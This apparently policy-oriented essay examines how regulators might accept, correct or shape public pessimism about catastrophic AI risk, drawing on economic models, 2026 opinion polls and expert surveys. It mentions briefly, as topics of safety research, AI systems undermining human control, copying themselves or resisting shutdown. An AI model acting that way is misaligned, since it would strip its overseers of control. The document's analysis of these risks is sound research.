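# How regulators should handle public and stakeholder pessimism about catastrophic AI risk

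## The regulator's three choices: accept, correct or shape beliefs

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, partly because they worry about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. No such disaster has ever happened, but many members of the public, and some of the people who build the systems, think one is more likely than regulators do. A regulator who disagrees with them still has to decide how to respond to their view.

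Legislators sometimes set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" risk. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. Debates about AI ending civilisation concern far greater harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether the systems undermined that control or people passively gave it up.

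Pessimism here means assigning catastrophe a higher probability than the regulator does. A pessimist's estimate may be more accurate than the regulator's.

A stakeholder is anyone who influences the regulator's decision or is affected by it. That includes the developer, its investors and its customers, but also people who never use the product, because it can have external effects. These are harms or benefits to people who did not choose the activity that causes them. People who think a car is unsafe can decline to buy it, but they cannot opt out of the risk from a dangerous AI system that someone else has released.

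Economists also distinguish risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from ambiguity, where they are unknown. AI catastrophe looks much more like ambiguity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a risk "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". Many people dislike ambiguity in addition to disliking danger. So when someone says "don't release this", the regulator cannot tell from the demand alone whether that person thinks the danger is high or just objects to gambling at unknown odds.

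Faced with pessimism, a regulator can do any of the following, or some mixture.

- Accept it, which means basing policy on people's beliefs. For example, the regulator blocks a release because the public thinks it too dangerous, although its own staff disagree.
- Correct it, which means moving the beliefs towards the evidence. For example, the regulator publishes its safety tests, including the bad results, so that people can revise their estimates.
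- Shape it, which means influencing the beliefs because of the effects they have. For example, the regulator plays down the danger because frightened patients would refuse a diagnostic tool that could save their lives.

Correcting and shaping beliefs can look the same from outside, since in both cases a government is trying to change people's minds, but they have different tests of success. Correction works if beliefs end up matching the evidence, while shaping works if people behave as the regulator wants, which a false belief might achieve better than a true one. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a higher perceived risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in prevention, because people who expect extinction do better to consume before it arrives. If so, a regulator who wants voters to fund safety research has a motive to understate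 the danger, even to voters whose estimate is accurate.

### A running example

Suppose a company wants to release an AI system. Release would bring a benefit of 1, and a catastrophe would cause a harm of 50. The public puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, the regulator at 1% and the developer at 0.1%. These numbers are invented. A harm of 50 is far too low for extinction, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

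If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of release is 1 − 50p, which reaches zero at p = 2%. A safeguard that halves p removes half of the expected loss of 50p, a gain of 25p. If the safeguard also reduces the value of release by 0.3, it is worth adding when p is above 1.2%.

| | Probability of catastrophe | Value of release | Worth of the safeguard (cost 0.3) | Value of release with the safeguard |
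|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10% | −4 | 2.5 | −1.8 |
| Regulator | 1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Developer | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.675 |

The public wants the safeguard, the developer does not, and the regulator narrowly rejects it. The regulator's risk estimate differs by a factor of ten from both the developer's and the public's. The regulator still agrees with the developer on policy, but disagrees with the public on the decision at each threshold because their estimates lie on opposite sides of both.

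The regulator could compromise by allowing release but requiring the safeguard. That is the best policy for someone who puts the probability between 1.2% and 2.8%, but nobody in the example does. The public would still prefer no release, and the regulator would be requiring a safeguard that its own estimate does not justify. There may be other good reasons to compromise, but these expected values don't support it.

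The example also assumes that everyone counts the same benefits and harms. In practice, external effects would give the developer different incentives from everyone else, even if they all agreed on the odds. A developer who kept the whole benefit but bore only 5 of the 50 in harm would expect to gain 0.5 from release, even using the public's estimate of 10%.

### How much to spend on prevention

Real policy estimates are about as sensitive as the invented one. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much of its GDP a country should spend on lowering the chance that AI causes human extinction. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more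 than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

That would be the value of removing the risk entirely, and money may not be able to do that. So in Jones's model people divide their income between consumption and prevention for some years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. They should keep spending until the last dollar of prevention adds only as much expected future life as it costs in present enjoyment. If s is the share of income that goes to prevention, this gives

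s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where δ is the extinction risk, η is the percentage fall in that risk when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Putting in 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v gives 1.8%. This is only a rough lower bound, because η and δ both change as spending rises, and Jones solves the full version numerically.

His baseline assumes a one-time risk of 1% that would materialise after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and a total outlay of one year's GDP over the decade would cut it to 0.75%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%.

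The optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is halved to 0.5%, and rises to 23.2% if the risk is doubled to 2%. At 0.1%, the developer's figure in the running example, the optimal amount is zero. Jones gives no result for the public's 10%, but solving his equation at that risk yields about 40% of GDP. If the three parties in the example all accepted his model and every other number in it, they would therefore ask for about 40%, 16% and nothing.

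Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the uncertain inputs drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, average spending rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified, which Gilson (2026) translates into more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

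The weakest input is probably the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. If spending a year's GDP eliminated 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the baseline answer would drop from 15.8% to 7.2%. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions whether "spending on safety" can be separated from slowing AI down, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. He also asks whether the model should allow for ambiguity aversion, because it treats the probability of extinction as a known number.

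### How much risk to tolerate

Jones takes it for granted that somebody will build the technology. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether anybody should, and what chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it.)

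In the model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without AI. The alternative is an AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work and makes the main economic decisions. If its goals fit human welfare, growth jumps, perhaps to 30% a year. If they don't, everyone dies at once and welfare is zero from then on. If p is the probability of that outcome, W₀ is welfare without the AI and W₁ is welfare with a well-behaved AI, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p)W₁ = W₀, so the largest tolerable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁.

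With 30% growth and future welfare discounted at 3% a year, the result depends almost entirely on the planner's risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last column below applies the limits to the beliefs in the running example.

| Risk aversion | Largest tolerable risk of immediate extinction | Who would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Public, regulator and developer |
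| 1 | 45% | Public, regulator and developer |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | Developer only |
| 2 | About 0.001% | Nobody |

The limit drops sharply between a risk aversion of 1 and 1.5 because welfare has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. People who already live well are some way towards that ceiling, so extra growth cannot offer them much to make up for losing everything. At 1 or below, enough consumption can raise welfare without bound, so a fast-growing future can outweigh a large chance of death. Other assumptions matter far less. At a risk aversion of 1.5, for example, raising the growth rate from 5% to 40% moves the limit only from 0.11% to 0.30%.

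Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 for the parameter that decides the result, and most empirical estimates support that choice. But those estimates come from how individuals trade off consumption. Economists have never measured the parameter for gambles with the whole species, and Growiec and Prettner admit that nobody knows whether the same number should apply.

In each of these rows, the planner makes the same choice whether the probability is 10% or 1%, so it doesn't matter whether the public or the regulator is right about it. The planner goes ahead if risk aversion is 1 or less and refuses if it is 1.5 or more. A regulator could spend years correcting the public's estimate and then find that they actually disagreed about how much a richer future is worth.

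The tolerable risk also depends on the kind of benefit AI brings. In slides on an earlier model, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year, Jones reports a tolerable risk of 33% when risk aversion is 1, and of 2% or less when it is 2 or 3. If AI also halves death rates by curing diseases, even a planner with a risk aversion of 3 accepts a risk of about 25%. That planner is weighing one risk of death against another, so the diminishing value of consumption no longer limits the risk worth taking.

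### Pessimistic compared with what?

To call someone pessimistic is to compare their estimate with another one. Here the other estimate is the regulator's, because the regulator has to decide. Road deaths and house fires have a better benchmark, because anyone can count past accidents and see whose estimate was closer.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of p(doom), the probability of AI catastrophe, rest on theoretical arguments and personal judgment, without historical data or a standard method. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect range from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the assessment of loss-of-control risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

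Researchers test AI systems for worrying abilities, such as copying themselves or resisting shutdown, but it is difficult to turn the results into a probability. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence insufficient to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would develop into a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored the existing studies for validity and found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but attributed this to immature testing rather than low risk. A regulator who cited the weak evidence as proof that a 1% estimate was right and a 10% estimate wrong would be misreading it.

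The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle much either. A release would go safely 90% of the time if the public's 10% estimate is right, and 99% of the time if the regulator's 1% is right. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would, after one safe release, still give the public's a 48% chance of being right. It would take about 25 safe releases to make the regulator's estimate ten times as likely as the public's, and about 250 to make the developer's 0.1% ten times as likely as the regulator's 1%, again starting from equal odds. These calculations also assume that every release carries the same danger, which may not hold because each new system is more capable than the last.

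Some of the disagreement may not even be about the same event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that estimates can differ because people have different time horizons, safeguards or endpoints in mind. The reverse also happens, and two people can give the same number for different reasons. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making (p₂), that its goals conflict with ours from the start (p₃), and that, if they don't, they go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). Then

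p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who puts all four probabilities at 50% gets a 19% risk of catastrophe. Someone who is certain that the technology will arrive, but gives it a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance of going wrong later, also gets about 19%. When the technology arrives, the first person's estimate doubles to 37.5%, while the second person's stays the same.

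## What the public, experts and developers believe about AI catastrophe

In September 2026 a researcher publicly quit Anthropic, a leading AI company, because he feared that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the same company, then said the chance of this within the next decade was above 10%. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight.

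Over the next few weeks, several pollsters asked the public about the danger. Public First, a London firm, polled six countries for the news organisation Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the American results, and IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, in Ukrainian, covers all six countries. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives its dates and sample. In October, Ipsos asked Americans to rate extinction alongside other AI risks, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the pace of development, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans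 say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the results. The table starts with a poll from before the warnings, which Jain describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

| Poll and date (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 US registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |
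| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| The same, six countries | Over 2,000 in each | The same | 55–65% at least moderate | IRTAFAX |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 US adults, online | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
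| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 US adults | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from AI? | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |

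### What the answers measure

The share of Americans who seem worried about extinction from AI ranges from 27% to 73% across polls. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in the questions.

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The regulator in the running example, who puts the risk at 1%, could truthfully answer "very concerned", because a 1% chance of everyone dying is serious. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, interprets the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That may be right, but it shows only that these people put the risk above near zero, and they may be no more pessimistic than the regulator.

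Public First came closer to asking for a probability. The median American answer was "moderate", but one person might call a 1% chance of extinction moderate because the stakes are so high, while another might use the word for 20% because it is well below half. In the running example, the release would go ahead at 1% and be blocked at 20%. A 10 September question from the British pollster YouGov, *The possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026), has the same problem because it offers "realistic" and "unrealistic" as answers.

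Asking for a percentage brings other problems. People tend to round to multiples of five or ten, which obscures estimates such as 1% or 0.1%, and some write 50% when they mean that they have no idea. Suppose 90 people out of 100 believe the risk is 1% and the other ten write 50% because they have no idea. The average answer is 5.9%, far above the 2% at which the release in the running example stops being worthwhile, although nobody has concluded that the risk is that high. The median is still 1%, so a regulator should probably look at the median first. Verbal scales are no better at the low end, since the regulator's 1% and the developer's 0.1% might both count as "very low", which would hide a tenfold disagreement.

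Respondents may also have different disasters in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Still, the answers reflect more than a general dislike of AI. In Ipsos's October survey, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Extinction came last, at 33%, so many people who rated other risks high did not rate extinction high.

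How pollsters recruit respondents matters most for extreme answers. Roser leaves out polls of online panels that anyone can join, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. The 17% who answered "almost certain" in an online poll may therefore include some people who were careless or joking. The October survey used a randomly recruited panel, so its 33% is one of the more trustworthy figures, though "high risk" is no more precise than "moderate".

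### Before and after the September warnings

The September polls were taken in an unusual month, but answers to the few questions that had been asked before suggest that general attitudes hardly changed. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of Americans who say AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

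The larger change took years. Roser reports that in 2021 about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, still before the warnings, the ratio was more than five to one (52% against 9%). Fears of disaster are also several years old. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports a May 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 67% expected consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control.

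It is harder to tell whether the September warnings raised people's estimates of extinction risk in particular. The 27% in June and the 33% in October are close but not comparable, because the first is the share of voters who said "likely" and the second is the share of all adults who said "high risk". In March, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but that figure is not comparable with Quinnipiac's 73% either. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings, and its title suggests that they had some effect there. To find out how much of the fear will last, a regulator would have to ask the same question again in a quieter month.

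### Fear alongside daily use

Many people who worry about AI also use it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that more Americans were using chatbots while views of AI tilted negative, even among younger adults. In the October survey, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

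External effects probably explain this better than shallow fear does. A frightened person who gives up chatbots loses their benefit and still faces the risk. The October answers fit this explanation, since 57% of Americans called AI bad for society but only 49% called it bad for them personally.

Almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, though most of them had only cut back, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Economists call this averting behaviour, which means acting to protect oneself from a perceived danger. These changes are self-reported, and actual usage figures might differ.

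More experience might also make people less afraid. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries in which frequent users generally trusted AI more and felt better about it. But the United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell said the data cannot show whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more.

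Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, expects people to fear AI less as they gain experience with it. He points out in Digi24 that in five of the six countries Politico surveyed, at least a third of respondents rarely or never use AI. But in the United States so far, opinion of AI has worsened while use has grown. Even if chatbots did reassure their users, a pleasant experience with today's products would be little evidence about the danger of much more capable systems.

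A better reason to doubt the depth of the fear is that it seemed to matter little politically, at least before September. In Jain's June poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Anyone who expected AI to kill everyone would presumably put it near the top. But people may also ignore a danger because they feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the *Terminator* films to the Associated Press and said he had no way to control what happens, though his main worry was losing his job.

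### From fear to policy preferences

Most people want tighter rules, but support for stopping AI depends heavily on which options a poll offers. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing development and continuing it for the benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. In Opinium's British poll, 37% favoured a pause until stronger safeguards were in place and 18% wanted to stop development altogether.

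Safety standards are more popular than any of these. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent standards, even if that slows development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that likely voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute is an advocacy group, so its question wording deserves some suspicion, but the independent polls also found support for standards.

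This is a little surprising if the public thinks the risk is 10%. In the running example, someone with that estimate would block the release even with the safeguard. People who prefer standards to a ban may believe the risk is lower than they reported, or they may expect standards to work very well. At 10%, the release becomes worthwhile if the safeguard removes at least 86% of the risk, rather than the half assumed in the example.

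Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment to measure how much each part of a policy matters to people, which questions about a single trade-off can't show. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in their aim (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and in whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

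Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44% of the time. This 12-percentage-point gap was about four times the effect of either other feature. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which narrows the overall gap. When the aims differed, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

People clearly prefer safety, but by less than some polls imply. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, Americans said by 73% to 23% that developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. The gap between that poll and the seven-country result may come partly from averaging across countries. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance (p = 0.072).

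Respondents in different countries disagreed more about who should regulate AI. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to firms, but Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference.

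Respondents who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally favoured safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference. This links fear of AI to policy preferences, but not fear of catastrophe specifically, because respondents were asked whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to society. Someone worried about surveillance or unemployment could also answer "risk". Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the features of proposals but could not randomly assign people's fears, so they cannot show that the fears cause the preferences. Their respondents came from commercial online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education, although the results held among those who passed a demanding attention check.

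Even people without much fear of AI often want more regulation. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 US citizens what impact AI would have on the country over ten years. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 83% of those who expected a very negative impact thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive one. A regulator who persuaded the public to be less pessimistic would probably still face considerable demand for rules.

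### Experts and developers

The people who study and build AI disagree at least as much as the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

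Overall, 43% agreed that the risks were overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both. These views are consistent, since someone can think a 10% estimate of the risk is too high and still worry about a 1% risk. About half also said that AI systems better at science than the best human scientists should come "eventually, but not soon" or never.

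Field's sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Only about 10% of the people contacted replied, and the sample included just ten safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship. People who join such a fellowship are likely to be worried already. The survey is also nearly two years old. An earlier survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Field cites, is even more outdated, but it covered far more researchers, and roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

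Working in technology doesn't seem to make people much less worried. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. Industry leaders disagree about the risk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called in September for slower development, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, played down the dangers. About half of Americans told Public First that AI leaders who warn of human extinction really believe it, while 26% suspected the warnings were marketing.

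Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers a decade of AI development, whereas the public's similar figure in the running example covers one release. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over 20 independent releases in that decade, each would carry a risk of about 0.5% and, on the example's numbers, would be worth allowing. With only five releases, each would carry a risk of about 2.1%, just too high to allow without a safeguard. A regulator who used a ten-year estimate to decide on one product could therefore overstate the danger several times over. But approving every release because each looked safe enough would still mean accepting the full 10% risk over the decade.

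On this evidence, AI safety researchers, some of whom work for the developers, are probably the most pessimistic group. Academics and industry engineers are divided and lean slightly towards thinking the danger is exaggerated. Views among the public span the whole range. In Politico's six countries, an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a far more pessimistic view than Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10% chance, while between 22% and 33% saw little or no risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found a milder difference by social position. Well-educated, well-paid professionals and managers preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other people did.

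A regulator who puts the risk at 1% can't simply tell the public that experts are less worried, because that is true of only some experts. The developer in the running example is the least worried of the three parties, but a company that shared Hubinger's view could be more worried than its regulator.

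## How beliefs about AI catastrophe form, compared with economic expectations

In the running example, the public's estimate is a hundred times the developer's. Beliefs about inflation rarely stay that far apart for long, because people can compare them with actual prices. Economists have studied beliefs about inflation for decades, and their findings help explain why beliefs about AI catastrophe are much harder to correct.

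### How people learn about inflation

The simplest theory, rational expectations, assumes that people use all the information they have and make no systematic mistakes. Their forecasts may be wrong in any given year, but the errors average out to zero. If households expected 2% inflation year after year while prices rose 5%, they would notice and adjust.

Real households fall short of this. Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, used more than 50 years of American survey data to show that people give extra weight to the inflation they have lived through. A simplified version of their learning rule is

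new estimate = old estimate + (3 / age in quarters) × (latest inflation − old estimate)

Each new quarterly inflation figure moves a 30-year-old's estimate 2.5% of the way toward the latest rate, but a 60-year-old's only 1.25%, because the 60-year-old has lived through 240 quarters rather than 120. This helps explain why young Americans expected higher inflation than older ones in the late 1970s, since they had lived with high inflation for a larger share of their lives.

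People also change their expectations when given new information. In *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022) randomly assigned nearly 20,000 Americans to receive different facts and texts. Telling people the Federal Reserve's inflation target changed their inflation forecasts about as much as having them read the Fed's full policy statement. News articles about the Fed's meeting had about half the effect.

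People often make mistakes about inflation, but they get many chances to correct them. Prices change every month, and anyone who forecasts next year's inflation will know in a year whether they were right. They also have a reason to care, because a bad forecast can cost them money on a pay deal or a fixed-rate loan.

### Why experience can't do the same for catastrophe

Nobody alive has experienced an AI catastrophe, and an extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. If people judged the risk of extinction from experience, as they do with inflation, they would all put it close to zero. Many don't, so their estimates must come from something other than experience.

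Most people have little to gain from a more accurate estimate of AI risk. Studying the subject for a month doesn't change the danger they face, because one person's opinion almost never determines whether a company releases a system. By contrast, someone who works out next year's inflation can use that estimate to choose a better mortgage.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't encourage honest forecasts of human extinction. Forecasting tournaments often penalise a forecast by the square of its error. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance gets a penalty of 0.01, and one who gave it 0.1% gets a penalty of 0.000001. If everyone dies, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.998, but nobody is left to record them. A forecaster who cares only about recorded penalties should therefore say 0%, whatever they believe.

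Reputation probably works in a similar way. People who predict extinction lose a little credibility each year it doesn't happen, while people who predict survival never would, because nobody would be left to see that they were wrong. But frightening predictions also attract attention, so it isn't clear that public statements understate the danger overall.

### What interest rates reveal

Financial markets look like a way round this, because investors have to act today on what they expect over the next 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have none. When fewer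 people save, borrowers have to pay more. In its simplest form the relationship is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time, and ρ is their impatience, which includes the chance of dying. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

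In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put published forecasts of AI progress into a fuller version of this model. They assumed that advanced AI, if it arrived, would have a 15% chance of wiping out humanity and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without advanced AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either such AI was probably a long way off or investors were making an enormous mistake.

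The rate had risen to 2.75% by 31 March 2026, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview with one of the three economists. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but Halperin considered it within historical norms and attributed the rise mainly to monetary policy. He still thought investors were giving little weight to an economic explosion in the near future.

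Even if he is right, we can learn very little from interest rates about whether people expect catastrophe in particular. In the blog post's model, raising the chance that advanced AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because utopia and extinction both discourage saving. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on asset prices in its model, because nobody needs savings in either case.

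A modest extinction risk also has a tiny effect. Under the formula above, a 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years would add about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 1% risk would add about 0.03. The disagreement between the public and the regulator therefore amounts to roughly a third of a point. The actual rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, probably because of inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Tariffs may also have an effect, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a Federal Reserve governor who argued that tariffs were pushing the underlying rate down.

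Other expectations about AI would move rates in different directions.

| What investors expect from AI | Effect on long-term real interest rates |
|---|---|
| Much faster growth, widely shared | Up |
| Human extinction | Up |
| A disaster that destroys wealth but leaves survivors | Probably down, as people save for protection |
| More uncertainty about future growth | Down, for the same reason |
| AI income going mostly to people who already own wealth | Disputed |

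Catastrophic AI risk includes disasters that kill many people but leave survivors, so pessimistic investors could push interest rates either way. The conflicting findings in the last row come from two papers by the same economist. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that rates rise as households compete for wealth that will give them a share of AI's future labour. His second paper, as quoted in the newsletter of the media company Blockworks, finds that the risk-free rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

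Bond prices seem to react to AI news, but not as the simple theory suggests. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026, a later version of their paper) looks at US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

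Taken at face value, the simplest model implies that an average release lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of utopia or extinction by 0.098 percentage points (or lowered the growth they expected by half as much). Over 30 releases, the drop in probability would add up to nearly three points. Investors would have had to start with an estimate of about 3% a year, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions restrictive and discuss other explanations, for example that good news about AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

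Bets on catastrophe are also hard to collect. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone overnight can't profit by betting that interest rates will rise, because other investors would never have time to realise their mistake. As Chow and colleagues point out, that person could borrow instead. If you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and you borrow $10 without interest, you expect to repay only $5. But most people can't borrow much to act on such a belief, so their fears may barely affect prices.

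Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to existential risk, so their best evidence is about how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups changed their plans a great deal, but they were responding to a working drug or a blood test, and people who worry about AI have no comparable evidence.

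### Dread, stories and trust

Without a record of past harm to consult, people judge a danger by how it feels. In *Perception of Risk*, Paul Slovic (1987) reported how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by riskiness. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each year. Laypeople also considered whether a risk seemed uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic (dread), and whether it was new, invisible or slow to show its effects (unfamiliarity).

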